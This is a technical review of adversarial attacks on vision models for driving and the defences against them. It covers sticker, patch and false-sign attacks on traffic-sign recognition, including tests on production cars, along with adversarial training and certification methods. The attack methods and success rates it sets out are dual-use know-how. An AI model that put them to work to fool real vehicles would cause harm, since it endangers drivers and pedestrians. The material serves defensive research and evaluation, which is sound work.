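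This shows that norm budgets are a convenient way to search for a subtle attack. It is otherwise limited evidence for them, because the rules favoured small changes. The judges saw the original and gave the highest marks to images that matched it. The winner's largest budget was also eight times the usual 8/255.

### Images from generative models

Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) describes one that can generate an unlimited number of natural-looking adversarial images. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another that adds noise to the diffusion model's internal version of a real photograph, makes a small change there, and lets the model restore the picture. Images made this way to fool one ordinary classifier also fooled four adversarially trained ones 62.8% of the time on average,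 compared with 21.0% and 29.5% for two pixel attacks.

Pan and colleagues measured visibility only with automated scores, including LPIPS, the learned distance from the perceptual studies. Such scores can differ from human judgments. In their tests of two earlier attacks, DiffAttack's images were much closer to the originals than ACA's, with LPIPS distances of about 0.14 and 0.38. But Fazlija and colleagues' participants gave ACA's images the better average rating, −1.16 against −1.39. The two studies attacked different models. LPIPS also measures closeness to an original that the participants usually did not see, and an image can differ greatly from its original and still look real.

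Some of this work concerns vehicles. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) applies the approach to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents an attack that seeks designs a model classifies as a traffic sign but people do not, which is almost the opposite of the contest's aim. An earlier method often failed because it left in features such as the word "STOP", and 68% of participants in a user study recognised its images as signs. Attacks of this kind also struggle with signs that the image generator has not learned to draw. In one test, the success rate was 82.2% for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed-limit signs. The new attack is meant to overcome both problems. The 2018 contest would have rejected such designs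 because it required that people recognise the object, but a car that falsely detects a stop sign could brake unnecessarily.

### Objections to human judgement as the limit

Human judges are slow and expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack at about £215. GPT-4o could rate a full set of 2,966 altered images for about $4.90, but it flagged only 29% of images from the least noticeable attack. The contest would have kept the cost of human judging down because a single image can break a defence, so judges would not need to label thousands. Adversarial training is harder to adapt, because without a norm budget the trainer can no longer just copy each altered image's label from the original.

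Results would also have been hard to compare. A defence that errs on one image in ten and one that errs on one in a billion both count as broken when someone finds a mistake. A defence that survives for 90 days might be excellent, or the prize might have been too small to attract good attackers. Defences are easier to compare by their robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget.

The contest also could not have proved that a model never makes a confident mistake. Such a proof requires a mathematical description of the allowed inputs, and "any picture that three people would call a bird" is not one. The contest could have shown that a defence was weak, but the best evidence it could have given in a defence's favour was that many capable people had failed to break it.

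For vehicles, the most serious problem is abstention. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a home assistant that can ask its owner to confirm when it is unsure who should receive a sensitive message. But a driver might take a second to respond, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 44 feet in that time. The 80% rule would also have allowed a model to abstain on one clear sign in five, which may be acceptable in a contest but not on a road.

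In the contest, an attacker who made the model abstain on every image would have gained nothing. On a road, abstaining once need not be dangerous, because a car can sometimes wait for the next camera frame or consult a map. But a sticker that made the model abstain throughout the approach to a sign would leave the car to brake, hand control to the driver, or carry on without having read the sign.

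## Norm-trained classifiers tested against stickers and eyeglass frames

Training a model against a pixel-norm budget could work well even if the budget describes no real attacker, provided that resistance to small pixel changes carries over to physical attacks. In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by trying two defences that other researchers had not broken, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, against two published physical attacks.

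### The tasks and the models

One attack used the 2017 stop-sign stickers. The other used printed eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of the image, with a pattern that makes a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. Any wrong answer counted as a success, which made the attacker's task easier than in 2017.

The sign classifier was a small four-layer network that distinguished 16 American signs in 32-by-32-pixel images with 98.69% accuracy. It correctly classified all 40 stop signs before the researchers attacked them. The face classifier was a larger network, which they adapted to recognise ten people in 224-by-224-pixel images.

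Wu and colleagues used L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 for adversarial training. Training directly at 16/255 made no progress, so they also trained models in stages, starting at 4/255 and doubling the budget until it reached 32/255. For randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, they used three noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1) and 1,000 copies per image.

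### Accuracy under the physical attacks

The attacker improves the pattern on the stickers step by step, so more steps make a stronger attack. The table gives the share of the 40 stop signs that each model classified correctly. It includes the best adversarially trained model and the best smoothed model.

| Model | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
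| Adversarial training in stages to 16/255 | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Smoothing, noise 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Most of the other adversarially trained models did little or no better than the ordinary one. Even the best correctly read only seven more signs than the ordinary model under the strongest attack. With 40 signs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the ranking of the two defences is uncertain. Smoothing clearly helped, although the model still lost more than a third of its accuracy.

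Both defences did worse on faces. The best adversarially trained model, with a budget of 8/255, identified fewer than 70% of unaltered faces and fewer than 40% of people wearing the frames once the attack was strong enough. Staged training preserved more of the accuracy on unaltered faces but gave much less protection. The smoothed models' accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

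### Whether the training had simply failed

These results have two possible explanations. The defences may not have worked at all, perhaps because resisting every change in a norm ball is too hard to learn, or they may have worked against norm attacks without protecting against stickers and frames. To find out which, Wu and colleagues ran PGD against the smoothed models and the models trained in stages, using the norms each defence was meant for. The sign tests covered all 16 kinds of sign.

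| Task and attack | Ordinary model | Defended model | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, L-infinity 8/255 | 24.65% | 86.76% | Staged training to 16/255 |
| Signs, L-infinity 16/255 | 5.14% | 54.01% | Staged training to 16/255 |
| Signs, L2 of 1 | 25.78% | 55.69% | Smoothing, noise 0.25 |
| Faces, L-infinity 8/255 | 0% | 73.62% | Staged training to 16/255 |
| Faces, L2 of 3 | 3.19% | 82.98% | Smoothing, noise 1 |

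The defences had therefore worked against norm attacks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that such attacks are a poor match for physical ones. The face results strongly support this. A smoothed model identified 83% of faces under a norm attack but fewer than 20% under the eyeglass attack.

The sign results are less clear. Staged training added about 49 percentage points of accuracy against an L-infinity attack of 16/255 but only 17.5 against the stickers, which fits the researchers' explanation. But smoothing added about 30 points against an L2 attack of 1 and 37.5 against the stickers, from almost the same starting accuracy. On this evidence, smoothing helped at least as much against stickers as against the L2 attacks it was designed for. The comparison is rough because the sticker test used only stop signs.

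### Training on a rectangle

Wu and colleagues then kept adversarial training but replaced the norm ball with a threat model in which the attacker places one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any colours. They reasoned that stickers, frames and many other physical attacks cover part of the object, and that the need to avoid suspicion limits the size of the covered area but not necessarily its location.

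Running PGD at every position would be slow, so the researchers chose the position first. They slid a plain grey rectangle across the image, two pixels at a time for signs, and kept the position where it most increased the model's loss. Then they ran PGD on the pixels inside it. A 7 by 7 rectangle has about 170 such positions in a 32 by 32 image, so running 30 steps of PGD at each would take about 5,000 steps per image. This method needs about 170 quick checks and 30 steps. A faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and checks only those.

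The best model trained this way correctly classified 90.5% of the stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack. The 2017 sticker pattern was a collection of small rectangles, so the model had not trained on the exact attack. Its accuracy on all unaltered signs was 92.51%, down from 98.69%. The faster version was 95.82% accurate on unaltered signs and 84% accurate on attacked stop signs.

The 90.5% is somewhat inflated because it was the best result from 16 versions, which differed in the rectangle's shape, the search method and the number of PGD steps and were all tested on the same 40 signs. Accuracy did not rise steadily with more steps, which suggests chance played a part. Still, the worst of the 16 classified 71% of the signs correctly, more than the best smoothed model did.

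Rectangle training also protected much better against the eyeglass frames and against patches designed to work on any object. The next table shows accuracy when a patch covers 10% of the image.

| Model | Faces | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.21% | 58.62% |
| Adversarial training in stages to 16/255 | 34.38% | 70.21% |
| Smoothing, noise 0.5 | 58.83% | 68.17% |
| Rectangle training | 97.83% | 88.41% |

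Norm-based training helped somewhat on signs but could reduce accuracy on faces. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the ordinary face model was right 80.69% of the time, and the one norm-trained in stages up to 16/255 was right 48.26% of the time. Rectangle training worked less well against larger patches. The face model trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image dropped from 81.24% accuracy to 24.19% as the patch grew from 20% of the image to 25%.

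Training against rectangles gave face classifiers no useful protection against L-infinity attacks. At 4/255, the rectangle-trained models had accuracies between 0.43% and 3.4%, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary model. Wu and colleagues called their method "largely unhelpful" against these attacks, but that understates their results on signs, where an attack at 8/255 left the ordinary model with 24.65% accuracy and the rectangle-trained models with 39% to 47%.

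### Simulated and printed attacks

Wu and colleagues added the stickers and frames to existing images digitally, which probably made the attacks stronger than printed ones would be. This makes the success of rectangle training more convincing but weakens the case against norm-based training, because a model that misclassifies images with simulated stickers might be more accurate with real ones.

Printing can weaken an attack a great deal. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added by computer lowered one object detector's average confidence in the objects from 0.96 to 0.55, but with printed copies it was 0.88. A second detector's confidence was 0.98 without patches, 0.77 with digital ones and 0.93 with printed ones. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026)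 reports consistently high success rates for patches that the researchers printed, placed in real scenes and filmed. Printing is therefore not a reliable defence, though a digital test may exaggerate how badly a model would do on a road.

### A contrary result from malware detection

Wu and colleagues pointed out that norm-based training had worked in another field, the detection of malicious PDF files, which Tong, Li and colleagues studied in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik worked on both that paper and the sticker study.

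A detector of this kind converts a file into a list of numerical features. The real attack in this study, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, then runs each new version in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm. The norm-based substitute changes the features directly, with a penalty that grows with the L2 size of the change. The resulting features may not correspond to any working file.

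Tong and colleagues trained detectors against each attack, then used EvadeML to try to disguise 100 malicious files. The table shows how many files the detectors still caught.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Norm-based training | Training on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, which uses the file's structure | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost, which uses the file's structure | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, which uses the file's content | 2 | 100 | 96 |

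Norm-based training transferred completely for one detector and partly for the other two. To improve the weaker results, the researchers kept the same norm penalty but changed the threat model so that the simulated attacker couldn't alter features that a real attacker must preserve to keep the malicious code working. SL2013 then caught 87 files and Hidost caught all 100. For SL2013, only eight of about 6,000 features needed this protection.

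Detectors trained on one real attack, EvadeML, caught none of the files in most tests with another, MalGAN, whereas the norm-trained detectors with protected features caught all of them. A simplified attack can therefore be better to train on than a realistic one if it covers more of what attackers might try. Rectangle training may have worked for a similar reason, because the rectangle can appear anywhere and contain anything, even though it doesn't closely resemble a sticker or a pair of glasses.

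### Attacks that the defender did not expect

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* measured transfer more broadly by training 48 models and running eight kinds of attack on photographs in 100 classes. Models trained with L-infinity or L2 budgets had not seen six of the attacks, which included warping, artificial fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of the image. For each attack, the score compares a model's accuracy with that of models trained against that attack, and a score of 100 means it did equally well.

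An ordinary model averaged 14.0 on the six unforeseen attacks. Training with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 tripled this to 42.3, so norm-based training carried over to some very different image changes. With a budget of 32/255, the average fell to 31.8, although the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

L2 training transferred better, with a best average of 50.7, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%. L2 training also gave much better protection against every unforeseen attack except fog. Training against both norms at once doubled the computation required and raised the average by only 0.2.

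These results are the best evidence in this group for norm budgets as a training method. Even so, the norm-trained models scored far below models trained against a particular attack, which often scored above 90 on it. None of the surprise attacks was an opaque sticker, though the snow attack covered small parts of the image. L2 training helped least against fog, which would matter more to a driver than most of the other attacks.

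### Detectors and adversarial clothing

More recent work on object detectors suggests combining the two threat models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, wanted a detector that could find people despite printed patches and adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers most of the body. They found that L-infinity training gave some protection against patches, while training on small patches alone gave poor protection against the clothing.

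Doubling the size of the patches used in training made the detector much less robust to various attacks. Li and colleagues suspected that the larger patches left too little of the object visible for the model to learn from.

To solve this, they altered each training image in two ways. They put a patch at a random place on each object, divided it into squares and kept the half of the squares where changes affected the model most. They also added a faint L-infinity perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image, which exposes the model to changes everywhere without hiding the object. Against two kinds of adversarial clothing, a detector trained this way reached 60.2% and 56.4% average precision, a measure that penalises both missed people and false detections. The first figure was 29.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier defence.

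Using 4/255 perturbations as one part of the training improved protection against a wearable attack, even though no one could wear such a perturbation. Li and colleagues evaluated the result with attacks unrelated to that budget.

### Driving planners that resist patches

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked driving planners with both patches and small pixel changes, so their results allow a comparison in the other direction, from resistance to patches to resistance to small pixel changes. They did not retrain the planners to withstand either attack. The table gives the share of simulated scenes that ended in a collision where the planner's vehicle was at fault. The collision rates before the attacks differ because the patch tests used only scenes with another vehicle nearby.

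| Planner | Patch: before and after | Digital attack at 8/255: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3%, 13.6% | 1.0%, 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3%, 10.7% | 11.3%, 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6%, 9.1% | 9.5%, 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7%, 2.9% | 7.9%, 25.8% |

GTRS-DP was the least affected by patches and the most affected by the digital attack. Its overall driving score, which also covers things like staying on the road, fell by 2.9% with patches and 80.1% with the digital attack, so testing it only with patches would have made it look robust.

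The patch attack was harder to carry out because one patch had to work in many scenes, while the digital attacker computed a new perturbation for each scene. Bouzidi and colleagues gave this as the reason the patches did less damage, and warned against treating GTRS-Dense's small losses as evidence of general robustness.

For the GTRS-DP planner, the digital attacker's ability to alter the whole image probably mattered more than its ability to adapt to each scene. In another experiment, they computed a single perturbation at 8/255 and added it unchanged to every frame, so the digital attacker also had to rely on one design. It still cut GTRS-DP's score by 75.6% on a smaller set of scenes.

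The patch results are unstable. In one recorded drive, patches raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 8.3% to 33.3%, much more than in the full test. The collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so the drive may have contained only a dozen scenes. All the patches were simulated.

### Defending vision-language driving models

Models that combine camera images with language are harder to defend by adversarial training. Peng and colleagues consider it impractical for large ones because it takes too much computing power and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Their defence instead classifies incoming images as clean, patched, or perturbed all over, without changing the driving model's weights.

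To distinguish patches from norm-limited perturbations, the system reconstructs each image and checks where the errors fall. Errors concentrated in one connected region suggest a patch, and errors spread across the frame suggest a norm-limited perturbation. The system covers a suspected patch with grey. For a whole-image perturbation, it adds corrective words to the model's instructions. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against whole-image perturbations.

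Researchers have only begun to compare how well different vision-language driving models withstand physical attacks. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) calls their robustness unclear and presents a method for testing several designs with patches in a driving simulator. The attacker does not need the model's weights, but the patches exist only in simulation.

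## Physical attacks tried on traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Researchers have rarely tried physical attacks on production cars. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most relied on recorded data or simulators, partly because of cost and safety regulations. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports what it describes as the first large-scale test on production cars.

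### Four cars and three attacks

Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance feature that reads signs with a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they labelled C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they named five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they had tested. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed-limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

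They estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure looks too high, because it counts every car sold by the five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

The researchers tried to hide real signs from the cars by attaching printed patches. They chose the three published methods whose inventors had shown that a patch could also hide a sign from models it wasn't designed for. These were RP2 (2018), which extended the 2017 sticker attack to detectors; SIB (2019); and FTE (2022), which had already worked on one unnamed production car. None of the inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Against the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the inventors' versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

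The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each patch against one of two public detectors, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and hoped that it would transfer to the cars. They tested three attacks with both detectors on five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away.

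The tests measured what the dashboard displayed to the driver, not whether the car would brake. The cars did not show each detection as it happened. A speed limit, for example, appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing it.

### Results on the road

The table compares how often a car failed to show the sign with the success rates in the original papers, where the attackers also had no access to the target model.

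| Attack | Original paper | C2, stop sign | The other four pairings of car and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Of the 30 combinations, only RP2 designed against Faster R-CNN and SIB designed against YOLO v5 worked, but both worked every time. A patch designed on a free public model could therefore reliably hide a stop sign from a popular car. FTE, which had the best record on academic models, failed on all four cars.

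Three runs are too few to show that a particular combination never works. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues explained that testing one car already took more than two hours, and that the light would have changed too much if they had continued. But 28 combinations failed every time, so it is unlikely that many of them work often.

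### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the reason. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, for example by displaying a speed limit as they passed the empty spot. C1 showed no such memory.

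Driving software commonly tracks objects from frame to frame, but it usually drops one that has been missing for about three seconds. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took. Wang and colleagues called this spatial memorization.

Because a car with such a memory needs to detect a sign only once, a patch meant to hide a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half, so that its average success rate over all frames is 50%. It would never hide a sign, because the car would already have memorised it, but it would always make a false sign appear.

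Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let d be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) chances to memorise it. If the attack works at each chance with probability x, its overall success rates are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. The full version lets x vary with distance. It treats the chances as independent, which probably exaggerates the gap between the two attacks, since a patch that fools a model at one moment is likely to fool it at the next.

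The formula can reverse a comparison between two attacks. One version of SIB is meant to hide stop signs, and another is meant to make them appear.

| SIB attack | Average over frames | Estimate with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, attacker knows the model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, attacker knows the model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, transferred to other models | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, transferred to other models | 31.7% | 64.2% |

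The formula also suggests that the tests on real cars made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. At 5 miles per hour, a car has six times as many chances to memorise a sign as at 30. Suppose memorising takes one second, the car can detect the sign from 30 metres, and the patch works 90% of the time at each chance. The attack would then hide the sign on about 79% of approaches at 30 miles per hour, but only 24% at 5.

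Memory alone does not explain the differences between the cars. C1, which had no memory, detected the stop sign in every attack, while C2, which had memory for stop signs, missed them in two attacks. Wang and colleagues called memory one potential major factor.

They did not test whether a car could be made to read one sign as another, which the 2017 stickers were designed to do. The outcome would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. If it keeps the first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away, where a sticker covers very few pixels. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attack using a speed-limit sign only has to work at close range.

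### From missed frames to a missed stop

Even ordinary tracking can make an attack on single frames harmless. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, Wang, Luo and colleagues put full-size printed stop signs with attack patterns beside a road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. Then they simulated a car that missed the sign at the same rates and used tracking, planning and control methods from real driving software.

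The most successful attack, RP2 against YOLO v2, had an average success rate of 71.2%. But none of the five pairings of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the car was always tracking the sign before it had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLO v3 under the SIB attack still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

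The figure of 71.2% is also inflated. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign. The attack scored almost 100% in those five ranges even though the detector missed the sign without it. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion. As a car approaches a sign at a steady speed, its camera records many more frames in which the sign is small than frames in which it is large. Earlier attackers had optimised for all sizes equally. The new attacks used a realistic mix of sizes and concentrated on the distances at which a missed sign could still affect whether the car stopped in time. These changes raised the share of tests in which the car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points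 on average. One attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100% at 35 miles per hour, but was only 10% at 25 miles per hour, even after a further adjustment.

The original failures also depended on the settings and the target. With other tracking and braking settings, one unmodified attack made the car run the stop sign in about 18% of runs. An unmodified adversarial T-shirt, which hides its wearer from detectors, made the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. A success rate on single frames is therefore a poor guide to an attack's effect on the car, and can be too high or too low, unless it is reported with the distances at which the misses occur.

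### Size, time in view and small self-driving cars

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested how large an attack has to be and how long it has to stay in view. The researchers hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. With one pedestrian, the car never stopped in ten runs, although the driving model detected extra stop signs. The attack worked only when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the picture was as big as a real sign.

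They then split the picture between two pedestrians of normal size. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it stopped in five of ten runs when they walked alongside it and stayed in view. It also stopped in three of ten runs for the plain flower picture and in one for ordinary clothes. These few runs are better evidence that time in view matters than that the adversarial pattern does.

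*AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing only some camera frames was enough to degrade driving significantly in a simulator. The study tested end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into driving decisions and may have nothing like a sign memory.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared digital and physical attacks on a small robot car that follows a track at walking pace. They measured how far each attack moved the steering value from normal.

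| Attack | What the attacker changes | Average steering deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.018 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Camera frames inside the software | 0.272 |
| PGD | Camera frames inside the software | 0.419 |
| Projected lane lines | Light on the track | 0.274 |
| False steering command | The command sent to the controller | 0.723 |

The two pixel attacks had an L-infinity budget of about 57/255, seven times the usual 8/255. They also required an attacker who had already broken into the car's software and could rewrite frames before the model received them. A projector attack needed no such access and had the same effect as the fast gradient sign method. An attacker with access to the software could also replace the steering command directly. That produced the largest average deviation, though it varied greatly between frames or trials. PGD's computation reduced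 the frame rate by 68.5%, so its deviation may be partly due to delay.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robot left its lane, and results from a slow vehicle with one camera may not apply to a full-size car. But physical patches can also control a vehicle's movement. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a small car to drive straight, then steered it left and right by switching between patches. The car followed the whole sequence in both test locations.

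### Safe cars or weak attacks

The low success rate on production cars may be encouraging. Sign memory protects against any patch that fails even briefly, whatever its design, so a defence against hiding has to restore only one detection. But these particular patches may also have failed because they transferred badly to the cars.

There is good evidence that these attacks transfer poorly between detectors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that, in a digital test, SIB's false stop sign fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but its success rate against other detectors was mostly below 5%. An attacker who obtained a car maker's model could design a patch for it directly and would probably do much better than Wang and colleagues.

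The same paper's new attack, which uses an image generator, worked far better on production cars. It made two of them display a false sign, either a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a children-crossing sign, in 97% of runs. In a simulator, its false stop sign made the car stop every time, while three older designs never did. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised the new design from 30 metres away and SIB's from only about 15.

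People were harder to fool completely. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the false stop sign was real, and 41% thought it was the kind of image they might see in daily life. So most people would not take it for a real stop sign, but many might find it odd.

This 97% is not directly comparable with the earlier 6.67%, because making a sign appear is easier than hiding one when the car keeps detected signs in memory. Neither study identifies the cars it tested, so outsiders cannot check whether the systems were the same. Still, the 97% result makes it hard to argue that physical attacks on production cars generally fail.

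### Too narrow and too generous

A budget of 8/255 per pixel value is too narrow to describe what an attacker beside a road can do, because it excludes the physical attacks that worked in these studies. Patches, false signs and projected lane lines are all visible, and they can change the pixels they cover by far more than 8/255.

A pixel-norm budget also allows the attacker too much control. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 45 metres in about 3.4 seconds. Its camera, recording 1,600 by 900 pixels at 20 frames per second, captures about 67 frames in that time, containing about 290 million colour values. A budget applied to each frame lets the attacker adjust each of those values separately, whereas someone with a poster chooses one picture, and distance, angle and light determine how it looks in each frame.

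A defence can safely assume an attacker stronger than the real one, as Wu and colleagues' rectangle training did, but only if the assumed attacker can do everything the real one can. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can alter the whole sky but cannot turn part of a white letter black, as a sticker does. A car maker that defends against this attacker could therefore give up accuracy to resist changes that nobody at a roadside can make, and still be vulnerable to the sticker.

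Testing the model alone with a pixel budget gives every frame the same weight, although some frames matter more to whether the car stops. In the 2023 simulations, missing a sign at 40 metres made no difference to whether the car could stop, but missing it repeatedly just before the braking point could make the car run the sign. A pixel budget does suit an attacker who has broken into the camera feed. It is also reasonable to use one only to test the model, while engineers deal with tracking, memory and braking elsewhere.

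A roadside attacker's limits depend on the size of the object, how long it stays in view, the light, and what the car does with each detection. Engineers can measure all of these, and some researchers now state robustness requirements in physical terms. For a car that remembers signs and needs 15 metres to stop, a useful test would check whether a patch of a given size can keep a stop sign undetected from the moment the camera could first read it until the car is 15 metres away.

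## What a norm certificate guarantees for a road-sign classifier

A norm certificate is a proof that a model gives the same answer for every image in a given norm ball, including images that no attacker has tried. Testing can't guarantee this, because a model that survives every attack in a test may still fail against the next one. The two main ways to obtain a certificate are to pass bounds through the network layer by layer, or to classify many noisy copies of the image and count the votes.

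### Pushing bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with a range. If a value is 0.5 and the L-infinity budget is 0.1, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. The method uses these ranges to compute a range for each unit's output in the first layer, then repeats this for each later layer up to the final class scores. If the bottom of the range for "stop sign" is above the top of the range for every other class, the classifier will label every image within the budget a stop sign.

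These ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose a network's only inputs are two pixel values, a and b, which both equal 0.5 and can each change by up to 0.1 in either direction. One hidden unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative, as the units in many image networks do. The final score is 0.3 minus the two outputs, and a positive score means "stop sign". Each unit's output can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the calculated range for the score is −0.1 to 0.3, and the proof fails because that range includes negative scores. But the two outputs can't both be positive, because a can't be larger than b while b is larger than a, so the actual score is never below 0.1.

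Branch and bound fixes the proof by treating the cases separately. Only a − b can be positive when a is larger, and only b − a when b is larger, so the score is at least 0.1 in both cases. Real networks have thousands of such units, and each one that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that exact certification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The best current tools reduce the work by bounding each unit with linear functions of the pixel values instead of ranges, which partly keeps track of which units depend on the same pixels. They split cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

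### Counting votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. It adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer. If p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

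R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99, it gives 2.33.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes cannot change. The worst case is a network that separates two classes with a flat boundary and an attacker who moves the image straight toward it. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away, and the attacker must move the image that far to tie the vote.

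With noise of 0.25 and p of at least 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate a lower bound from samples. Suppose the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same answer. If p were below 0.99993, this would happen less than once in a thousand times, so 0.99993 is the lower bound at a confidence of 0.999. No result from 100,000 samples can give a larger radius at that confidence.

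| Noise (σ) | Radius if p is at least 0.99 | Radius if all 100,000 samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.8 |

The sticker in the earlier example, 7 by 7 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, had an L2 norm of 6.1, larger than every radius in the table. With noise of standard deviation 1, certifying a radius of 6.1 would require about 13 billion samples, all receiving the same label. A standard deviation of 1.6 would require only 100,000, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make a sign very hard to recognise. Balls of that radius around two similar speed-limit signs also overlap, so no classifier could classify every image in both correctly.

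Even the small radii are slow to compute. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, cite about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on one graphics card, using up to 100,000 samples. A car at 30 miles per hour travels nearly a mile in that time. Their method trains a second network to predict the vote in a single pass, then subtracts a safety margin measured on a separate set of images. It came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate. However, the margin is valid only for new images that resemble the ones used to set it, and an image that an attacker has already altered may not resemble them.

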